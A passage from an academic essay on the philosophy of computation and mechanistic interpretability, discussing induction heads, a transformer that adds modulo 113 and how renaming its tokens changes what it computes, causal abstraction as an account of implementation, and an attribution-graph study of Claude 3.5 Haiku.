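| Token | 17 | 52 | 8 | 30 | 17 |
| Trace of the token before | none | 17 | 52 | 8 | 30 |

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds to each position a trace of the token before it. This produces the bottom row of the table.
2. At position 5, the induction head forms a query from the current token, 17, and compares it with keys formed from the traces. Only position 2 has the trace 17, so position 2 matches best.
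3. The head copies the token at position 2, which is 52, and raises its score as the next token.

Researchers call the second step prefix matching and the third copying. The rule depends only on which tokens are the same and the order in which they occur. Only these properties matter in Piccinini's account of digits and strings, too, so the rule already describes the circuit at the level of vehicles. The rule would still be true as stated however we renamed the tokens. Induction heads can also repeat arbitrary sequences, which may have no meaning.

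A label can even make the description worse. In a novel, an induction head might supply a character's surname after the first name, and a researcher who saw only such examples might call it a name-completing head. That label would wrongly suggest that the head does nothing with a repeated string of random tokens.

In large models the rule is less strict. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes experiments that removed the 1% or 3% of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. It concludes that these heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that they use a "fuzzy" version of matching and copying. A fuzzy rule requires only that tokens be similar, not identical. If the similarity is between vectors, we can still state the rule without mentioning what the tokens mean. But to say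 briefly which tokens count as similar, we would probably have to mention their meanings, and the same is true of the labels that researchers give to features in language models.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do this. Its input tokens are two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gave the right answer for all the training pairs, but did badly on the others until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

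Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It uses waves of several frequencies. For a frequency *k*, we can picture the numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle, where each step from one number to the next turns by *k*/113 of a full circle. If we write *w* for the angle 2π*k*/113, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, supplies the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
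2. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them compute the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). They use the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which has its highest possible value, 1, when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up these values over all the frequencies it uses, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

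The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. We can see why it needs several by scoring two candidate answers to 2 + 3, weighting every frequency equally for simplicity.

| Frequency | Score of 5 | Score of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The numbers 5 and 13 land at almost the same point on the circle at frequency 14, because they are eight steps apart and eight turns of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a full circle. At frequency 35, they land on nearly opposite sides.

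### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the network. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them significantly. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with only one frequency.

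Such patterns could be by-products of some other process, so the interventions are the strongest evidence. When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, it performed clearly worse. When they deleted everything except those five frequencies, its loss, the measure of error used in training, fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same score.

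The researchers needed to know which number each token stands for to find the patterns, because a wave shows up only if the tokens are in the right order. But deleting a direction from the neurons' activity has the same effect whatever we call the tokens.

### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can learn to add in more than one way. They call the algorithm above the clock, because it adds two angles. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the points for *a* and *b*. The average usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its direction indicates the sum. But its distance from the center depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, so the score of a candidate is

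|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

where the second factor is the clock's score. The pizza fails on opposite points. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A network can make up for this by using several circles.

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas. In a network with constant attention, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer depended much less on the difference between the inputs, as the clock formula predicts.

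Later work has questioned how deep the difference is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat clocks and pizzas as two versions of one abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and the frequencies together single it out. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

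In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that pure clocks do not arise in practice. They examined hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59. In the networks with ordinary attention, the input to the first layer of neurons had the same disc shape as in the networks with constant attention. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. If they are right, the attention heads do not add the angles by themselves. But Nanda and colleagues had attributed this step to attention and neurons together, so their circles, frequencies and output formula could still be correct.

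Research in 2026 has concentrated on single neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks in which each neuron works at one frequency and wrongly favors some answers, but the errors cancel out in a kind of majority vote. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that the phase of each neuron's output weights (the starting point of their wave) is the sum of the phases of its two sets of input weights. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always settle on a single frequency.

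These disagreements concern the shape of the activations, the operations that combine them and the pairs of inputs that are hard to get right, not representational content. Whether clocks and pizzas are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we count, as with the two gates whose voltage ranges differed slightly.

### Two ways to rename the tokens

Philosophers have described this network in terms of content. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes its algorithm as based on "representing numbers as rotations". But each input token the network receives is a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. The numeral "14" is our name for one position in this list, and nothing in the network connects that position with the number 14.

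The algorithm can be described without numerals. Each input token and each output token has an angle on each of five circles. Given two input tokens, the network combines their angles on every circle and gives the highest score to the output token whose angles best match the combined angles. This description covers every pair of inputs, and we can use it to predict what will happen if we delete one of the circles.

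We can now rename the tokens without changing any weights. The two renamings that follow are our own derivations, not results from Nanda and colleagues.

In the first, we choose a number *m* from 1 to 112 and rename each token *a* as *m* · *a* mod 113. The new names still add up correctly, because *ma* + *mb* = *m*(*a* + *b*). But the frequencies change. If *a*′ is the new name, then *a* is *m*⁻¹ · *a*′, where *m*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when we multiply it by *m* modulo 113. A wave with frequency *k* in the old names therefore has frequency *k* · *m*⁻¹ in the new ones. For *m* = 2, the inverse is 57, because 2 · 57 = 114, and frequency 14 becomes 14 · 57 = 798, which is 7 modulo 113. (Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* describe the same circle in opposite directions, so the table gives the smaller of the two.)

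| Name of token *a* | The network's five frequencies |
|---|---|
| *a* | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 2*a* mod 113 | 7, 39, 36, 21, 26 |
| 14*a* mod 113 | 1, 54, 11, 3, 36 |

The last row shows that we can turn any one of the frequencies into 1. McCracken and colleagues use this to compare neurons from different networks, first rescaling each neuron's inputs so that its frequency is 1.

In the second renaming, we call each token 4^*a* mod 227, so the names are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. These are the 113 nonzero squares modulo 227. Since 4^*a* · 4^*b* = 4^(*a*+*b*), and 4^113 is 1 modulo 227, the same network now multiplies modulo 227.

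| Name of token *a* | One run of the network | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 + 3 = 5 | 100 + 20 ≡ 7 (mod 113) |
| 2*a* mod 113 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 87 + 40 ≡ 14 (mod 113) |
| 4^*a* mod 227 | 16 · 64 ≡ 116 (mod 227) | 21 · 110 ≡ 40 (mod 227) |

Each column describes the same physical process, with the same activations at every step. All the equations are true, as are the corresponding equations for every other pair of inputs.

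### Multiplication that looked like noise

A recent study used a renaming very similar to the second one to make sense of a network. Earlier researchers had trained transformers to multiply modulo a prime number and reported that the networks seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network like that of Nanda and colleagues to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113, and renamed each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which we must raise 3 to get that number modulo 113. For example, 9 becomes 2, because 3² = 9. Under the new names, multiplying modulo 113 becomes adding modulo 112.

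| | Ordinary names | Discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with one dominant frequency (of 512) | 0 | 496 |

Nguyen concludes that the network multiplies by the same method that other networks use to add, and reports the same result for about 80% of the random starting points tried. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Nguyen does not delete frequencies, so the evidence that the network depends on these four frequencies is weaker. Still, the pattern was present under either set of names, though it was hard to see under the ordinary ones.

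One of the four frequencies, 56, is half of 112, so its wave alternates between two values. It separates numbers with even discrete logarithms from those with odd ones. A number is a square modulo 113 exactly when its discrete logarithm is even, so the wave also separates squares from non-squares. A researcher could correctly label this feature "even" if the inputs are named by their logarithms, or "square" if they keep their ordinary names.

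### What stays the same and what "addition" adds

Several things are the same under both renamings of the network that adds modulo 113:

- *The table.* A given pair of input tokens always leads to the same output token. Mathematicians call the pattern in this table a group, and all groups with 113 elements have the same pattern, whether we call the operation adding or multiplying.
- *The number of frequencies.* There are always five.
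- *The relations between frequencies.* The fourth frequency in the table above is three times the first in every row (42 and 14, 21 and 7, 3 and 1).
- *The effects of interventions.* Deleting a given circle does the same damage whatever its number.

We can recover a numbering from the network's behavior. We pick a token, call it "one", and enter it twice. We call the output "two", enter it together with "one", call the next output "three", and so on. After 113 steps we have numbered every token, and the network adds correctly under these numbers. We can start with any token except the one that leaves every other token unchanged, and the 112 possible starting tokens give exactly the 112 versions of the first renaming. So the network's structure determines that it adds modulo 113 under some numbering, but not which token is "one".

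This procedure assumes that we know which output token matches which input token. Nothing inside this network determines that, because the embedding and the output weights are separate matrices. If we relabeled each output *c* as 113 − *c* (leaving 0 unchanged) and kept the input labels, the network would compute the negative of the sum. When a language model generates text, each output token becomes an input at the next step, so the match has a physical basis. The carry wire in a binary adder similarly connects one stage's output to the next stage's input.

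The word "addition" therefore adds a connection between the tokens and numbers. This connection explains why the researchers chose this table and lets us use what we know about arithmetic, but it doesn't let us predict anything about the network that we couldn't predict from the table and the five circles. The word also doesn't describe the network's history better than "multiplication" would. Suppose a programmer had produced the training data by multiplying squares modulo 227 and then replacing each square with its position in the sequence 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, counting from 0. The data would have been the same, and so would every step of training from the same random starting weights, although the programmer's purpose would have been different.

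The renamings also don't support Shagrir's semantic view. His standard is whether states have the same or different contents, and neither renaming gives two tokens the same name, so the network would perform one computation under all of these names. Someone who individuates computations by the particular mathematical function on numbers, as Rescorla does for his divisor machine, would have to say that the network adds for one group of users and multiplies for another. That position is consistent, but the two cases would differ only in their users.

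The strongest case for calling the computation "addition" concerns what counts as a mistake. Early in training, before it grokked, the network was right on the pairs it was trained on and mostly wrong on the rest. It might have been miscomputing sums, or correctly reproducing a list of memorized answers. The training data can't settle which, because they covered only 30% of the pairs, but the researchers' purpose can, because they wanted a network that adds all pairs. We could state that purpose without numbers, as a table of 12,769 entries, so the standard for correctness does not strictly depend on content. But nobody would have chosen that table, or known how to fill in the missing 70%, without thinking of it as addition or some other familiar operation.

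### Another sense of "representation"

Papers about these networks often report that they learn "representations" of a group, but in a technical sense that is not in itself evidence for the semantic view. In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For the network that adds modulo 113, the matrix for *a* could be a rotation by the angle *wa*, since a rotation by *wa* followed by one by *wb* is a rotation by *w*(*a* + *b*).

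*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses this idea to extend the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues beyond addition, to groups such as the rearrangements of a list. Later researchers who studied rearrangements disputed that networks learn them in this way. On either view, the claim is about how matrices combine. A rotation in this sense need not be *about* the number 14, any more than the gears in a clock are, and it could not be mistaken about anything. Machine learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for almost any pattern of activations inside a network. Neither use implies content in the sense Fodor and Shagrir had in mind.

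## Which algorithm a network implements

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of how the network adds modulo 113 by deleting parts of its activity and measuring how much worse it performed. Causal abstraction uses this kind of test to define implementation, so that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues offer this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation. The definition doesn't require the system's states to be about anything.

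### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of others. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a circuit for a task that the psychologist David Premack devised. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For example, a pair of squares is like a pair of smiling faces, and a square with a circle is like a smiling face with a frowning one.

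The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. An XNOR gate computes each of the other variables, B1, B2 and C, and outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2.

An *intervention* overrides a mechanism, for example by holding B2 at 1 whatever A3 and A4 are. An *interchange intervention* takes the value from another run of the model. For example, we run the circuit on one input, the base, but give B1 the value it has on a different input, the source.

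A *constructive abstraction* links a detailed model L, such as a network, to a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. We assign each variable of H its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups, and we may leave some variables of L out. For each group, a map says which of its states correspond to which value of H's variable. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* on the groups that the maps cover,

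τ(Run(L after *i*)) = Run(H after ω(*i*)),

where τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on H. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm.

### A small network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network that implements the XNOR circuit. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. If we call the first row H1 to H4 and the second K1 to K4, the network computes:

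- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- K3 = H1 + H2 and K4 = H3 + H4
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4)

(The article prints the last two weights as +0.99, but with that sign the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs are mismatched.)

H1 and H2 are both 0 if x1 equals x2. Otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. We can therefore assign H1 and H2 to B1, which is 1 when the two units are equal, and H3 and H4 to B2 in the same way. We assign Y to C, which is 1 when Y is 0. The second row has no counterpart in the circuit.

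We can now test an interchange intervention. The base input is 1, 1, 0, 1, and we take the values of H1 and H2 from the source input 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Run | H1 to H4 | K1 to K4 | Y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with H1 and H2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

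The network outputs "not alike" on both inputs, but "alike" after the intervention. The circuit gives the same result, because B1 on the source and B2 on the base are both 0. The network and circuit also match on the remaining interventions, because the later units depend only on H1 + H2 and H3 + H4, and each of these sums is 0 or 1.

The maps must cover only values that the inputs can produce. If we set H1 and H2 both to 5 and leave H3 and H4 at 0, the units in each pair are equal, so B1 and B2 would be 1 and C should be 1. But Y is then 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which corresponds to C = 0.

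### Translating a network before grouping its units

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others trained a network on Premack's task and reported in 2024 that no grouping of its units matched the XNOR circuit. They found a match after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer. With two units, for instance, a rotation could replace the variables H1 and H2 with their sum and difference, suitably scaled. Intervening on only the sum then changes both units.

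In Geiger and colleagues' terms, a *translation* redescribes a network in new variables without losing information, so we can always convert back. An algorithm is an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. They say a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, given a suitable class of permitted translations.

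It is hard to say which class is suitable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit, which we will call the shortcut circuit. Its variable D1 compares A1 with A2, its variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the answer. But we can translate this circuit into the XNOR circuit by letting B1 be D1 and letting B2 be 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. To set B1 to 1, we have to hold D1 at 1 and rewire D2 so that it compares only A3 with A4. These operations are odd, but they behave like ordinary interventions. For example, we can intervene on B1 and B2 in either order with the same result.

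If we permit this translation, the shortcut circuit implements the XNOR circuit, although no part of the shortcut circuit compares the results of the two comparisons. Fodor's view would impose a different kind of restriction, since he could require the permitted operations to act on states that represent something.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we permit every translation. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

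1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, with no ties.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

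The theorem is weaker than their abstract's claim that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm". Because of the fifth assumption, it doesn't imply that a network that adds also implements a sorting program. The theorem is about the steps between input and output, as was Putnam's weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs.

The second assumption can fail, as it does in the hand-built XNOR network, where the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 give the same hidden activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if we ignore rounding. They also tried 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

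The proof constructs a suitable map. Suppose a network solves Premack's task in some unknown way, and we want to show that it computes B1.

1. We give each input a code number and translate the activations so that *every* new variable contains the code of the whole input. The input 1, 1, 0, 1 might have the code 13, and 1, 0, 0, 0 the code 8. We pick one new variable to stand for B1, since we can work out B1 from the code.
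2. An interchange intervention copies the source's code into that variable. The base's code stays in the others, so we get 8 in one place and 13 elsewhere. No ordinary input produces this mixture.
3. We are therefore free to choose which activations the mixture corresponds to. The algorithm combines a B1 of 0 from input 8 with a B2 of 0 from input 13, and answers "alike". So we choose activations that the rest of the network turns into "alike". The third assumption guarantees that they exist.

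We repeat the last step for every mixture. The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every intervention, because we looked up the answer when we built the map.

The map resembles the system that Chalmers could not quite exclude, in which every part stores the whole previous state. That system had to keep growing, but the map in the proof doesn't, because a single real number can hold a code for any input. A physical computer stores each activation in a limited number of bits, often 16 or 32, so one activation cannot have a different value for every possible text. The theorem therefore doesn't apply exactly to real computers, and it doesn't show that anyone could find such a map by training.

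### What flexible maps found in practice

To see how far the problem arises in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained different kinds of maps to match networks with algorithms. The simplest maps only group existing units. Linear maps can also rotate the activation space, and non-linear maps are small reversible neural networks. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on new test cases after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

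One experiment used a version of Premack's task with lists of four numbers instead of shapes and faces. With linear maps, the network's third layer matched the algorithm that computes B1 and B2 much less closely than earlier layers did, but with non-linear maps the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

One of the three candidate algorithms was hard to fit even with non-linear maps. It copies the first list of numbers, then works out the answer in a single step. The theorem applies to this algorithm, but its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, a non-linear map fitted those examples almost perfectly, so the full map was probably too complex for a reversible network of that size. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign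 of how contrived the maps in the proof must be, but the other two algorithms were easy to fit.

A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes, although two sizes never learn the task even with full training.

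These results on untrained models mostly reflect a weakness in the score. Every test case involves an intervention, so the activations pass through a map trained on a million examples. Without an intervention, an untrained model gets the task wrong. An algorithm that solves the task is therefore not an abstraction of the model, since the two must also agree when nobody intervenes on the hidden layers. Sutter and colleagues make the same point when they justify their fifth assumption.

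Their experiment with two rival algorithms is a greater threat to causal abstraction. Let *a*, *b* and *c* say whether three pairs of lists match. The algorithms

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*b* AND *c*) and *b* AND (*a* OR *c*)

always give the same answer but have different steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to follow the steps of the first formula, and others to follow those of the second. They then tested both algorithms on each network. The table shows the scores in the layer where they had trained the steps.

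| Steps the network learned | Linear map, first formula | Linear map, second formula | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | perfect | about 75% | almost no difference |
| Second formula | about 65% | perfect | both perfect |

We know which steps this network learned because the researchers trained it to follow them. They identified these steps correctly with linear maps but could not distinguish the two algorithms with non-linear maps.

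### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem without any translations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried to list every explanation that passed the usual tests.

They first ran each part of the network on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate whose values fitted its activity. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

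They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that matched its steps. They tried only two of 56 possible formulas for XOR and found 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

These totals exclude the alternative explanations that come from swapping the labels 0 and 1, which turns AND into OR. Méloux and colleagues always assigned 1 to the higher activations so that they would not count an explanation and its relabeled version separately.

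The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of matches for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

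The 45,543 interpretations are weaker evidence than the 159 matches. If part of a network still computes XOR after we delete everything else, that part can do the job alone, but the complete network may not rely on it. A network with spare capacity may contain several such parts and use all of them. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, so we can't infer from the total how many different algorithms fit. The 159 matches, by contrast, had to hold under interventions, and they include different algorithms.

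Both papers support the older worry that it is too easy to attribute computation to physical systems. But the warming rock matched a gate on one morning only, whereas these networks match their algorithms on every input tested and after interventions. A match is easy to find because an algorithm for XOR has very few variables, unlike the automata with 1,000 components that Chalmers discussed, and its network has to handle only four inputs. Consistent with this, the number of explanations falls when a network learns several gates.

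### Would a stricter class of maps help?

Most interpretability researchers already allow only linear maps, partly because the next layer of a network starts by adding up weighted activations and so can easily use linearly available information. This restriction resembles Piccinini's treatment of voltages, in which the right grouping is the one that the device's own parts respond to.

The results with rival algorithms favor linear maps, and so do the results from the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested. During training, the model's scores with linear maps roughly followed its ability to do the task, while its scores with the most complex map were almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say such results incline them toward linear maps, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

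The restriction to linear maps may also exclude genuine cases. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. No linear map separates positions stored in this way. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map, but linearity is at best a fact about some networks and not part of what implementation means. The restriction also doesn't make explanations unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without any translation.

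Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account suggests a different restriction. A physical state should carry no more information about the course of the computation than the computational state it maps onto. Sutter and colleagues do not discuss this condition, but we can apply it to their proof. The new variable that stands for B1 encodes the whole input. We can work out the final answer from the variable's exact value, but not from knowing only that B1 is 1. The map therefore fails, for much the same reason as the rock mapping.

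The condition also excludes the shortcut circuit, because B2 is 1 both when D1 and D2 are 1 and when they are 0, but the final answer is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The hand-built XNOR network meets the condition. When B1 is 0, H1 and H2 can be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, but every later unit responds to both pairs in the same way.

To get these results, we have to read the condition in a particular way:

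- It must apply to each variable separately. Taken as a whole, a state of the shortcut circuit is exactly as informative as the state of the XNOR circuit it translates into, because we can convert each into the other.
- It must concern what happens next, not what came before. In the XNOR network, we can tell from H1 and H2 which of two mismatched inputs was 1, and we can't tell this from B1.

The bigger problem is that trained networks are much less tidy than the XNOR network. In the Pythia experiments, half of a hidden layer stood for the algorithm's single variable. That half very probably also contains information about the names in the sentence, which helps us predict the answer. A strict condition would then exclude nearly every trained network, including those that do follow the algorithm. As with the NOT gate and its failing battery, we would need to know how much extra information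 is acceptable.

### New inputs and meanings as tests

Another way to exclude contrived maps is to test whether they work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the sentences used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with new names. They could no longer find a match for the untrained model, but the trained model still matched the algorithm perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. Apparently, the untrained model's map depended on the particular names used in training, while the trained model's map captured something more general.

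This test is useful, but it depends on which inputs count as new. The maps for untrained models had already passed an easier test with new sentences. The non-linear maps that could not distinguish the two rival formulas had also worked on cases outside their training data. If a network has only four possible inputs, as with XOR, a map that covers all four cannot be tested on new ones.

A theory of content could also restrict the maps, as Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla would suggest. Perhaps a network computes B2 only if one of its states represents that the two faces have the same expression. But the rival algorithms have the same inputs and outputs, so choosing between them would require a theory of what the network's intermediate states represent.

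It is also not enough for a state to carry information about whether the faces match. If different inputs always produce different activations, every layer carries this information, even in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the content of a middle state depends largely on its causal role in the algorithm the network implements. If so, we have to know the algorithm before we can determine the content, so we can't use the content to find the algorithm. A theory that assigned content differently would avoid this circle, but its defenders would have to show that it favors the formula the network learned.

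### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as an analysis of implementation even with no limit on the translations, so they do not add any of these restrictions to the definition. They hold that causal explanation is about control, and about what would happen if things were different. If an algorithm is an abstraction of a network under some translation, however strange, we can in principle use the algorithm to control the network, and we can change one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. They also see a benefit in the theorem, because its proof gives a method for finding the operations that provide this control.

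They put the stricter demands on explanation instead. If we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time, they think it would be hard to ask for more than an abstraction of this kind. But we usually want more:

- We have seen only a small sample of what the system does, and want to predict the rest.
- We want to know what the system will do after further training.
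- The task itself is open-ended, and often nobody has defined it exactly.

Suppose a child succeeds at Premack's task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she follows the XNOR circuit. We would then expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she failed, we would conclude that whatever in her corresponds to B2 does not stand for sameness in general. If we explained her success by the shortcut circuit instead, we would have no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows, because that circuit has no separate step for comparing the second pair.

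Geiger and colleagues report some evidence that this approach works for language models. In 2025 Jing Huang and others used linear maps to find the variables behind a model's answers, such as whether a price lies between two numbers. This helped them predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the question changed, for instance from one currency to another. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

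Under this division, a claim about implementation does not depend on how a system learns or what we want to know about it, but we learn very little from such a claim. If all translations count, a network trained on the first of the two formulas also implements the second, so reporting that it implements the first rules nothing out. For networks that meet Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, Chalmers's claim that very few systems implement any given complex computation no longer holds among algorithms for the same task.

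The researcher's claim is informative only if it specifies a class of maps, a set of interventions and a range of inputs. Because we choose the maps and the inputs, a critic might object that we also choose what the network computes, much as we choose one of Curtis-Trudel's labeling schemes. But once we have chosen linear maps and unfamiliar names, whether the match still holds depends on the network, and the test does not require the network's states to mean anything.

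## What labels for features add to a circuit

The network that adds modulo 113 has so few possible inputs that we can describe what it does by listing its output for each one. A language model accepts practically any text, so nobody can list all its inputs, and published descriptions of its circuits rely on labels for the parts. To find out what these labels contribute, we can try to describe one such circuit without them.

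### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, continues the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may simply have memorized the answer, or it may first work out the state and then the capital. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* explains in detail, works roughly as follows:

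1. They train a replacement for the model's neuron layers, made of 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. They keep the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
2. They look at texts on which a feature is active and give the feature a short label.
3. They calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the output on one particular text. The result is an attribution graph, from which they remove the weaker features and connections.
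4. They put features with related labels and similar roles into groups.

In simplified form, the graph for the Dallas text contains five groups.

| Group | Label | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas | Group 2 |
| 2 | Texas | Group 5 |
| 3 | capital | Group 4 |
| 4 | say a capital | Group 5 |
| 5 | say Austin | The token "Austin" |

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they inhibited group 1, groups 2 and 5 became less active, but group 4 hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited group 4, the model gave completions that were not capitals. In a graph for the same text with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", a group labeled "California" takes the place of group 2. When they inhibited group 2 on the Dallas text and activated the California group, the model answered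 "Sacramento".

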